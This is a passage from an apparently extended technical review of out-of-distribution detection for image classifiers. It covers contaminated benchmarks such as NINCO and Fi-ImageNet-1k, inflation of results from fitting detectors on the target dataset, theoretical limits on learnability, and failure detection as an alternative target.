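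Zhang and colleagues also define OOD formally, in terms of images together with their labels. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if almost all of its probability lies in a region where the ID distribution has none. The two overlapping Gaussians in Li and colleagues' example would not qualify. But viola photographs would count as OOD for a classifier trained only on violins, even if nobody could tell them from violin photographs, because the label "viola" never occurs in training. A detector receives only the image, so a test can satisfy this definition and still be impossible to pass.

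### Adding the foggy horse

The standard tests contain clear images of known classes, such as horses, and of new classes, such as okapis, but no covariate-shifted images of known classes, such as horses in fog. OpenOOD v1.5 adds "full-spectrum" tests, which include covariate-shifted images on the ID side. For ImageNet, these images come from ImageNet-C (corrupted images), ImageNet-R (other styles) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) (*Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2023). The detector should accept these images and still flag the new classes.

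Suppose a detector scores every clear horse above every okapi, and every okapi above every foggy horse. On a standard test with 1,000 clear horses and 1,000 okapis, its AUROC is 100% and its FPR@95 is 0%, so the scores don't show its weakness on foggy horses. If the tester adds 1,000 foggy horses to the ID side, only half of the horse-okapi pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 50%. To accept 95% of the 2,000 horses, the threshold must drop below the scores of all the okapis, which raises the FPR@95 to 100%.

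Real detectors do not fail this completely, but Zhang and colleagues report that the full-spectrum tests are a significant challenge for every method they tried. No method was best on all datasets. Altering the training images in various ways, a common way to make classifiers more robust, improved detection in both the standard and full-spectrum tests.

### Known objects in the unknown images

Whole-dataset pairing assumes that the OOD images contain no objects from the classifier's training classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this in *In or Out?* by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet. In three sets, more than half of the images they could judge contained an object from an ImageNet class.

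Some of these errors come from overlapping labels. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", while ImageNet has "hay". Others occur because an image happens to include an in-distribution object. Images in the Textures class "striped" often show zebras, and a picture of the sky may include a plane. Removing whole classes fixes only the first kind of error.

The table combines these counts with Rozumnyi and colleagues' EVA02-L results, which compare the full datasets with the cleaned samples. Each FPR@95 is the lowest among 21 detectors.

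| OOD dataset | Images with a known object | FPR@95, full dataset | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The penalty from contamination depends on the detector and can be larger for a better one. A detector that rejected every truly unknown image in Places and accepted 95% of the images with known objects, as it does with ordinary ImageNet images, would have a measured FPR@95 of 0.595 × 95%, or about 57%. That is much worse than the 25.3% in the table. The real detector scores better partly because it misses most of the known objects, so improving the classifier could make its result look worse.

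Bitterwolf and colleagues found examples of this. In a picture of a flying fox, an unknown class, a strong vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, so MSP accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 mislabelled the picture as "squirrel monkey", but with so little confidence that MSP flagged it, which counted as a success.

The flying fox picture also shows that the definition of OOD is debatable. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no known object. Someone who wants to identify the main animal might prefer the detector to flag the picture even if it also contains oranges.

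### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images from 64 classes. They chose each class after consulting dictionary definitions and biological taxonomies. They then inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen to remind them of possible matches among the thousand ImageNet classes. They removed any image that was ambiguous or showed even part of an object from those ImageNet classes.

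The Sumatran orangutan was excluded from the unknown classes because one name for the ImageNet class is "orangutan", even though the class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal, which resembles the known class "sea lion" but lacks external ears, was kept as an unknown.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detectors on NINCO, and many of them failed to beat MSP consistently across classifiers. They also made simple synthetic images, like those a broken camera might produce. Many detectors missed these supposedly easy cases, including some that did well on natural photographs.

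Researchers still use contaminated test sets alongside NINCO. OpenOOD v1.5 uses both NINCO and SSB-hard for near-OOD detection on ImageNet. When researchers average the two results, half of the near-OOD score comes from SSB-hard, where about two-fifths of the images contain known objects.

### New classes or merely new-looking pictures?

A dataset that contains no known objects may also look different from ImageNet. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) tried to isolate semantic shift from such differences in appearance by taking unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K.

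They first removed the ImageNet-1K classes, their narrower terms, and their broader terms, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". Then they removed all organisms, because ImageNet's hierarchy is inconsistent about living things. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but isn't listed as a broader term for "cattle". They also removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as a variety of something known. For example, a classifier that has learned only "dog" and "vehicle" may in effect separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat isn't clearly a new category.

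Finally, they spent 20 hours selecting classes by eye and another 6 reviewing the images. This removed pairs such as "aqualung" and "scuba diver", since nearly every picture of either shows a diver wearing an aqualung. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images from 637 classes.

The ImageNet-OOD paper compares how detectors respond to new classes, using the ImageNet-OOD dataset, and to familiar classes in an unfamiliar style, using ImageNet-R. It uses a network that was not trained on ImageNet to measure how far each image in the two datasets lies from its nearest ImageNet image. At similar distances, newer detectors such as energy, ViM and ReAct were better at flagging familiar classes in an unfamiliar style than new classes, which is the opposite of what a detector meant to find new classes should do.

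This comparison depends on one network's measure of distance, but two other checks support its result. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but sharply lowered the ViM and ReAct scores. Detectors also responded strongly to covariate shift when the classifier was a network with random weights, which had learned no classes.

Across nine detectors and 13 network architectures, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that newer detectors improved very little on MSP for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. They attribute the gains on earlier tests to how detectors treat misclassified ID images. Suppose a classifier calls a horse a cow with 55% confidence. MSP may flag the picture, which counts as an error because a horse is a known class. A detector that accepts the picture scores better without detecting any more images of new classes. But if the user wants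 warnings about wrong answers, MSP was right to flag it.

These results predate Mahalanobis++ and several of the other detectors compared earlier, so they do not rule out a detector that beats MSP. ImageNet-OOD also contains no animals or plants, and therefore no okapi. It removes many ambiguous cases, including some hard ones that a wildlife camera would need to handle.

### OOD and open-set methods on each other's tests

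Since OOD detection and open-set recognition have the same goal, a method that works on one field's tests should work on the other's. Wang and colleagues checked this with ResNet-18 classifiers. For OOD detection, they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six other datasets. For open-set recognition, they used four tests with classes missing from training. These are average AUROCs in percent for ordinary training:

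| Score | OOD tests | Open-set tests |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4 | 88.9 |
| Maximum logit | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| ODIN | 90.9 | 83.1 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, and Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation across the wider set they tried. This supports the view that the two fields developed separately for historical reasons, not because they need different detectors. The open-set tests are harder, as expected when the unknown images resemble the known ones more closely.

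Maximum logit and energy tended to do best across the tests. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because both scores respond to the length of the feature vector, which is usually greater for familiar images. They found that maximum logit still showed promise on large datasets, but in Lee and Kang's comparison of eleven ImageNet classifiers, it averaged slightly below MSP.

Outlier exposure was nearly perfect on many of the small OOD tests, helped less on the open-set tests and performed poorly on large datasets. Wang and colleagues measured distances in feature space and found that the training outliers overlapped with the OOD test images on the small benchmarks. When ImageNet is the ID data, it is hard to find outliers that cover the possible unknowns. This is consistent with the small gains on ImageNet-200 in the previous section.

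Wang and colleagues propose measuring the two kinds of shift separately, with the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which includes SSB-hard, for new classes (semantic shift), and ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for changes in appearance. The proposal is sensible, but SSB-hard is a flawed measure of semantic shift because Bitterwolf and colleagues found contamination in it.

### Does a more accurate classifier make a better detector?

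In 2022, Vaze et al. asked in the title of a paper on open-set recognition whether a good closed-set classifier is all you need. Closed-set accuracy is ordinary accuracy on the known classes. It is plausibly linked to detecting unknown classes, because a network that separates horses from cows by their finer details may also detect that an okapi's details match neither.

Wang and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers were better OOD detectors on small datasets but worse ones on large datasets. But Rozumnyi and colleagues later found that more accurate classifiers generally accepted fewer unknown images on Fi-ImageNet-1k, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between accuracy and FPR@95.

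The studies used different classifiers, detectors and unknown images, and Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best of 21 detectors for each classifier, so the results do not necessarily conflict. But accuracy is clearly not the only factor. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the FPR@95 in all seven pairs of otherwise matched classifiers, by 4.7 points on average. For classifiers based on CLIP, adding an intermediate training stage on about 12,000 ImageNet classes lowered it by 3.4 points and changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that pretraining data matter more than accuracy once a classifier is fairly good.

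### Unknown images from inside ImageNet

NINCO and ImageNet-OOD take their unknown images from outside ImageNet's test images, so a detector could exploit any difference between the sources. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this by searching ImageNet's 50,000 validation images for ones mistakenly given a known label.

They started with ReImageNet, a recent project that relabelled all of these images. Its annotators had left 2,597 without any ImageNet class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". For each one, Rozumnyi and colleagues gathered five kinds of evidence:

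- a description by GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the picture
- the known classes that annotators often confused with the original label

Two trained annotators independently labelled each image as OOD, ID or ambiguous. To label it OOD, they had to name what it showed and find no known object anywhere in it. If they agreed, their label was kept. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image was labelled ambiguous unless all three agreed.

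Only 655 images, or 25%, qualified as OOD, and they cover 522 classes. Another 962 showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even people who know the thousand ImageNet classes well make many mistakes when judging whether an image falls outside them. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside ImageNet, 197 contained an object from an ImageNet class.

More than half of the 655 images show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel, a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others are looser mismatches, such as a hexagonal pattern labelled as a honeycomb.

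DINOv3's FPR@95 of 64.4% was the lowest of any supervised classifier. The best ResNet-50 result was 80.2%. Rozumnyi and colleagues later extended the comparison to 30 classifiers, and none of the additional ones beat 64.4%. With only 655 images, the 95% margin of error is up to 3.9 points, so the difference between DINOv3 and EVA02-L, at 65.0%, is well within it. EVA02-L's 16.9% on NINCO is far too much lower than its 65.0% on these images to be chance.

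### Better negative labels

Vision-language models did somewhat better, but only with a suitable vocabulary. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight, and scores that used only the ID class names accepted at least 71.8% of the unknown images. With NegLabel and its usual WordNet vocabulary, the lowest rate was 68.9%.

A rule that picks words far from the ID names can discard the word the detector needs. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that people could easily confuse with each ImageNet class. The prompt's example answers for "German shepherd" included "Dutch shepherd". The resulting list of about 19,600 negative labels reduced the average FPR@95 across the eight models from 74.6% to 58.6%. The best result from any usable combination of model and detector was 51.3%, or 51.2% with the WordNet labels added.

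With the 522 correct names as the negative labels, the best model's FPR@95 fell to 6.0%. No real detector could have that list, but the result shows that the model's features can separate most of these images from the known classes given the right words. The close relatives don't suit every test. On iNaturalist plants, detectors using them accepted 40.4% of the images on average, compared with 1.2% for detectors using the WordNet labels. GPT-5.4 also helped describe the test images to the annotators, which may have slightly favoured its own vocabulary.

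The 64.4% is the error rate on a set deliberately made up of the hardest cases, not on typical unknown images. Every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k had already fooled the people who built ImageNet. The classifiers may also have learned some of the same mistakes. The training set probably contains tayras labelled as weasels, which would teach a classifier to accept a tayra as a weasel.

### Learning to recognise the dataset

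All the tests so far use only a few OOD datasets, and some detectors are fitted to OOD images before testing. The usual safeguard is to fit on one half of an OOD dataset and test on the other. This prevents the detector from scoring well by memorising individual images, but it can still learn what images in the Textures dataset look like, for example, and do well on the second half without getting better at recognising other unknowns.

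Lee and Kang measured how a detector's AUROC changes when it trains on images from the same OOD dataset it is tested on. In their "reported" condition, the detector trains on half of the OOD dataset that supplies its test images. In their "held-out" condition, it trains on half of each of the other OOD datasets in the benchmark. The test images and the ID training images are the same in both conditions. Lee and Kang call the difference in AUROC the inflation.

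They ran the comparison on eleven ImageNet classifiers with five OOD datasets, and on six CIFAR-100 architectures with six. The reference is VarRatio, which uses no OOD data. The "13 summary scores" include the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the top two logits. These are average AUROCs in percent:

| What the fit uses | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
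|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, chosen on a validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, chosen on the target dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| 13 summary scores, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| All features, neural network | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

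The linear fit to all the features has an AUROC of 98.91% on ImageNet. This drops to 91.65% on an OOD dataset not used for fitting, which is still better than VarRatio but keeps only about a quarter of the apparent gain. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC drops from 94.51% to 74.70%, which is worse than with no fitting.

The difference is even greater at a fixed threshold. FPR@95 rises from 5.0% to 35.3% for the ImageNet fit and from 26.2% to 79.8% for the CIFAR-100 fit. Someone relying on the reported score would expect the CIFAR-100 detector to miss about a quarter of unknown images, but it would miss about four-fifths.

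### Why the gain disappears

Ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters memorises its training examples, does not explain these results. Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as the input and increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000. The reported AUROC on ImageNet rose from 92.09% to 93.36%, while the held-out AUROC changed little, from 90.15% to 89.81%.

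It matters more whether the fit can use information about which classes an image resembles. For instance, texture photographs might often lie close to "honeycomb". A fit could then use closeness to "honeycomb" as a sign of novelty, which would help detect other texture photographs but not unknown plants.

To test this, Lee and Kang fitted a linear model on each image's distances to all the classes and the length of its feature vector. One version listed the distances in a fixed class order, and the other sorted them by size, which hides the classes they belong to. The numbers were otherwise identical. On ImageNet, the average inflation was 8.33 points with the class order and 3.11 points without it. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 and 6.83 points. The class order increased the inflation for all 17 networks.

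A short formula explains the pattern for linear fits. Rescale the features so that their spread is the same in every direction. Let Δ be the vector from the average ID image to the average image in the target OOD dataset, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the corresponding average vector for the other OOD datasets. A fit that has seen the target can point straight along Δ and separate the two averages by ‖Δ‖ standard deviations. A fit to the other datasets points in their shared direction and achieves only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is therefore

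‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

If ‖Δ‖ is 2 and θ is 60 degrees, the separation drops from 2 standard deviations to 1. For Gaussian scores with equal variance, this lowers the AUROC from 92% to 76%.

In the ImageNet experiments, cos θ averaged 0.91 for inputs that hide the classes and 0.42 for inputs that reveal them. The predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973. The formula assumes that ID and OOD features have the same covariance, so it describes the neural networks only by analogy.

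More variety in the OOD training data reduces the inflation. When the fit used class distances in a fixed order, the inflation on ImageNet fell from 13.65 points with one other OOD dataset to 8.33 with four, and it was still falling. Lee and Kang's benchmarks have too few datasets to show where the decline would stop.

### Why tuning one constant is exempt

Researchers often choose a detector's constants using the OOD validation data that OpenOOD supplies. Lee and Kang tested this practice on a score equal to the distance to the nearest class minus α times the variance of the class distances. Choosing the constant α on the designated validation dataset did not measurably inflate the results (−0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100).

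There are two reasons for this. First, a single α only changes the balance between two quantities, neither of which indicates the class an image resembles, so it can encode little about which dataset it was chosen on. Second, most of the test images come from datasets that were not used to choose α, so the procedure is already close to a held-out test. Choosing α separately for each target dataset did inflate the scores somewhat, by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100.

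The exemption has a small flaw because the validation images come from datasets that also appear in the final tests, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100. One of the five ImageNet results and one of the six CIFAR-100 results therefore involve a source already used for validation. The practice is safe partly because tuning improves the results so little. The tuned score beats VarRatio by about 0.3 points on ImageNet and is 0.1 points behind it on CIFAR-100.

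### How many alarms are right?

As an earlier example showed, most alarms can be false when unknown images are rare, and the false share rises when the unknowns are hard to detect. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, 1% of them OOD, and uses the best supervised detector on Fi-ImageNet-1k, which has an FPR@95 of 64.4%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images | about 36 | about 64 | 100 |
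| ID images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The detector raises about 531 alarms, of which 36 (just under 7%) are correct. A flagged image is still nearly seven times as likely to be OOD as a randomly chosen one. But someone who checks every alarm will look at about 14 known images for each unknown one, and the detector will miss 64 unknown images.

Most alarms would still be false if the unknowns were easier. At EVA02-L's FPR@95 of 16.9% on NINCO, the detector would catch 83 of the 100 OOD images, but 14% of its alarms would be correct. Even if it caught all 100, that share would rise only to 17%, because the threshold rejects 5% of ID images by design. If fog or a new camera pushed more ID images below the threshold, a smaller share of alarms would be correct.

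A much larger share of alarms is correct when more of the images are unknown. If 10% of the images were OOD, the original detector would raise 356 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so 44% of its alarms would be correct. With only 1% OOD, a user who wanted half of the alarms to be correct would need a much stricter threshold. To catch the same 36 unknown images, the detector could reject no more than 36 of the 9,900 known ones, or about 0.4% instead of 5%.

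## Can a classifier detect unknown classes in principle?

Even the best detectors in the comparisons so far miss many unknown images. Li and colleagues argue that neither a better score nor a larger network can fully solve this problem, because detectors built on classifiers measure the wrong thing. Scores based on logits measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class applies, and scores based on features measure how unusual the features are. A user instead wants to know how likely it is that the image comes from a different distribution.

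Their claim is about what the network learns, not how hard the task is. Dogs are easy to tell from cars and trucks, but training a network only to separate cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn the features that distinguish dogs from both.

### Features that leave out the difference

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified 95% of test images from these classes. They then used dogs as the unknown class. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Presumably the network had learned to recognise something like fur or legs, which is enough to separate cats from vehicles but not from dogs.

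Networks trained on a thousand ImageNet classes have to learn much finer distinctions. But even with DINOv2 features, Li and colleagues' "oracle", a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD images, ranked over 5% of the pairs wrongly. They treat this error as irreducible, meaning that no detector using the same features could avoid it.

The 5% is an estimate of how much information the features lack, but "irreducible" is somewhat too strong a word for it. The oracle can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the images.

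Another cause of much of the error is that the Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space, although only a few may separate the unknown images from the known ones. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the best result. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, with vision transformers, closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

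No real detector could choose the directions this way, and the choice doesn't carry over to other unknown images. The 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. So the features often contain the necessary information, but finding it depends on knowing which unknown images to expect.

### Unsure about the label

Logits are computed from features, so a logit score can't separate images with identical features. It can also fail because uncertainty about the label differs from uncertainty about whether the image is OOD. For example, a classifier may assign 50% each to "horse" and "cow" for a photograph showing both animals, and MSP may then flag the image as OOD even though both classes are known.

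ImageNet has many pictures with several valid labels. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify them and tested whether logit scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD, but the AUROC was only about 60%. These pictures are an especially hard part of the in-distribution data, so the result shows a weakness of logit scores but doesn't measure their overall performance.

The opposite error occurs when a classifier is confident about an unknown image. All the logit scores performed at about chance level on the "striped" class of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this class often shows zebras, which ImageNet classifiers know, and this weakens the example. In a clearer case, a small network that Li and colleagues trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

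Combining the two kinds of score does not reliably help. Li and colleagues added a normalized MSP score to a normalized Mahalanobis score. The sum improved detection on Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

### Why more ID data can make detection worse

One response is to measure a different kind of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, as with the horse beside the cow. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is correct, given limited training data. An ensemble estimates it by training several networks on the same classes and measuring how much they disagree:

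entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads probability across the classes. If two networks both give a picture 50% for "horse" and 50% for "cow", the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives 99% for "horse" and the other gives 99% for "cow", the average is still 50% for each class, but the entropy of each network's prediction is only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement between the networks. A detector that uses only the disagreement would accept the first picture and could flag the second.

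Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate. With enough pictures of horses and cows, all the networks may classify an okapi as a horse. They argue that epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of unlimited ID data, even though images of unknown classes can still appear. They tested this by training a linear layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection performance fell toward that of a single model.

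That experiment suits the argument well because enough data can largely determine a single linear layer's weights. In a full network, many sets of weights might agree on every horse and cow but disagree on okapis, and more ID data would not necessarily remove that disagreement. So more ID data can weaken this kind of detection, but it's less clear that it always will.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

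In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study the more general question of when any algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone. They extend their 2022 conference paper, which dealt mainly with error rates, to cover AUROC.

In their framework, an algorithm receives n labelled ID examples and chooses a detector from a fixed set. In the simplest case, the detector's risk is its overall error rate,

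R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is the error rate on ID inputs, R_out is the share of OOD inputs it accepts, and α is the unknown share of OOD inputs at test time. A problem consists of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. OOD detection is learnable for a collection of problems if one algorithm gets close to the lowest risk that the set of detectors allows on every problem in the collection. The remaining gap must shrink to zero, at a rate that holds for all of them, as n grows.

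No algorithm can do this if the collection contains every possible problem, because some ID and OOD distributions overlap. Suppose a fifth of ID images show violins, a fifth of OOD images show violas, nobody can tell the two apart, and everything else is easy. If 10% of the test images are OOD, accepting the violin-like images causes errors on 2% of all images, while flagging them causes errors on 18%. If 90% are OOD, the two error rates swap. The training images are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that always makes the same choice will be 16 points worse than the best detector in one of them.

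Ruling out overlap between ID and OOD inputs is still not enough to make detection learnable. Suppose the ID inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and every OOD input is the same number, which lies in a tiny gap that contains no ID inputs. A detector that flags only that number would be perfect. But any finite training set leaves many gaps between its examples, and the training data don't show which one contains the OOD number. Flagging all the gaps would reject nearly every new ID input, and accepting them all would miss every OOD input.

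Fang and colleagues proved such a result for sets of detectors of limited complexity, which usually include networks of a fixed size. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended it to unrestricted sets. It shows that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) across all non-overlapping problems, where α is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. This limit is 25% when half the inputs are OOD.

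### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri also identify assumptions that help. They distinguish a stricter standard, under which the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is the same for every problem in the collection, from a looser one that lets the number depend on the problem. Under the looser standard, the algorithm may keep requesting examples until it has enough.

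| Assumption about the data | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a limit on how abruptly the ID or OOD density can change | Learnable | Learnable if the ID region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region (in two or more dimensions) | Not learnable | Not learnable |
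| No overlap, a convex ID region, and ID data with a density | Learnable | Not learnable |

If a gap of τ separates the ID and OOD regions, the algorithm can accept every input within τ of a training example, which makes it essentially a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts an OOD input, and it covers more of the ID region as examples accumulate. Limiting how abruptly the ID density can change has a similar effect, because the density must fall gradually to zero before it reaches any OOD input, so few ID inputs lie right at the border. This condition allows some near OOD detection, which Fang and colleagues had described as an open question.

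A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Photographs hardly fit the assumption of convexity, since the average of two horse photographs is a double exposure.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection without overlap is learnable if there are only finitely many possible inputs and the set of detectors is rich enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but a 32 × 32 colour image has about 10^7398 possible values, so this result is of little practical help. For collections with finitely many ID distributions, they show that detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single available detector is nearly optimal both at accepting its inputs and at flagging every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

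These results apply to density models as well as classifiers. Every successful detector therefore relies on some assumption about the unknowns, even if its designer never states it.

### How far the objections reach

The impossibility theorems require a detector to succeed on every problem in the collection, including ones where the unknowns lie in tiny gaps between training examples. A wildlife camera is more likely to encounter unknowns such as okapis and plastic bags than unknowns of that kind. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, and because typical cases are easier than the worst ones. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and the properties that make a benchmark easy may be missing where the detector is used.

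Broad pretraining is a stronger reply to Li and colleagues' argument. Their network confused dogs with cats because it could tell its three labels apart without learning features that distinguish the two. A network pretrained on many kinds of animals can have those features even if its final labels don't need them. Li and colleagues accept that such pretraining generally improves detection but maintain that scale alone doesn't remove the mismatch, and the DINOv2 results support them. Still, their argument is about what a classifier learns from being trained on its labels, so it is much weaker when most of the features come from pretraining.

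A detector can also be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity. A classifier is often uncertain about the label of a novel image, and a score based on that uncertainty may be useful if it detects five out of six unknown images. Some errors will occur because label uncertainty and novelty are different, but experiments are needed to measure how many.

Li and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability that an input is OOD, but doing so still requires assumptions about the unknowns, as the earlier example with two Gaussians showed.

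### Rejecting wrong predictions

For many users, the source of an image matters less than whether the classifier labels it correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right, and propose detecting everything outside it. They call this out-of-model-scope detection, and other researchers call it failure detection. The table compares an ideal OOD detector with an ideal failure detector, counting fog as OOD:

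| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ID input | Clear horse labelled "horse": both accept | Clear horse labelled "cow": only the failure detector rejects |
| OOD input | Foggy horse labelled "horse": only the OOD detector rejects | Okapi labelled "horse": both reject |

If only new classes count as OOD, the lower left cell is empty, because no available label is correct for an okapi. The upper right cell still contains errors that a perfect OOD detector does not flag.

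Guérin and colleagues measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect OOD detector would miss. They simulated the detector by using the true ID and OOD labels, and tested it with two network architectures. They paired CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with 27 OOD sets in total, made up of new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool a classifier). In most of the tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors.

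The share of a classifier's errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends heavily on how common the unknowns are. If a classifier with 94% accuracy on ID images receives 10,000 ID images and 10,000 images of new classes, it makes 10,600 errors, and the detector catches 94% of them. With only 100 images of new classes, the classifier makes 700 errors, and the same detector catches 14%.

Failure detection also avoids having to decide how degraded an image must be to count as OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any cutoff between ID and OOD would be arbitrary, but each prediction can still be scored as right or wrong. The most damaged images are an exception, since it may be unclear whether they still show a dog, for example.

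### Scoring the classifier and detector together

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument for changing the target and proposes measuring it with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). AURC is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all confidence thresholds. Suppose four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Accepting one, two, three or all four gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, so the AURC is about 0.15. If the wrong prediction had the lowest confidence, the AURC would be about 0.06.

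AURC improves when a classifier makes fewer errors, whereas an AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions measures only the separation. This matters when a detection method changes the classifier. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability of the true class, ranked errors better than softmax confidence averaged over 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC (6.7% against 7.3%, where lower is better).

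Jaeger and colleagues compared methods on six ID datasets, including wildlife-camera photographs and images of tissue. These are AURCs in percent for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, where lower is better. For new classes, they excluded errors on ID images, to keep the focus on the unknowns:

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ID images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
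| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers from SVHN | 45.6 | 47.0 |

Across the study, MSP or its averaged version was best or close to best on everything except new classes. OOD methods led mainly on far OOD images. This fits Li and colleagues' distinction, since label uncertainty is sensible to measure when the risk is mistaking one known class for another.

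A rounding problem may have made MSP look worse than it is. When the top probability is extremely close to 1, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so MSP can't rank those images against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for detecting misclassified images from 85.9% to 94.9%.

Later work has adopted and modified the new target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whatever their source. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the idea to camera-based aircraft landing and widens a model's scope to inputs where its output is accurate enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead defines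 an input as in scope if it activates the internal features that the model's predictions rely on. This is easier to check during a flight than accuracy, but it brings back the risk that the model gives a wrong answer on an input with familiar features.

The impossibility results for unknown classes still apply to part of failure detection. A classifier with no okapi class mislabels every okapi, so a detector that caught every failure would also have to catch every new class. Failure detection is also poorly suited to finding new species, because it flags misclassified images of known animals, such as badly lit horses, along with the okapis.

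## What changes in object detection?

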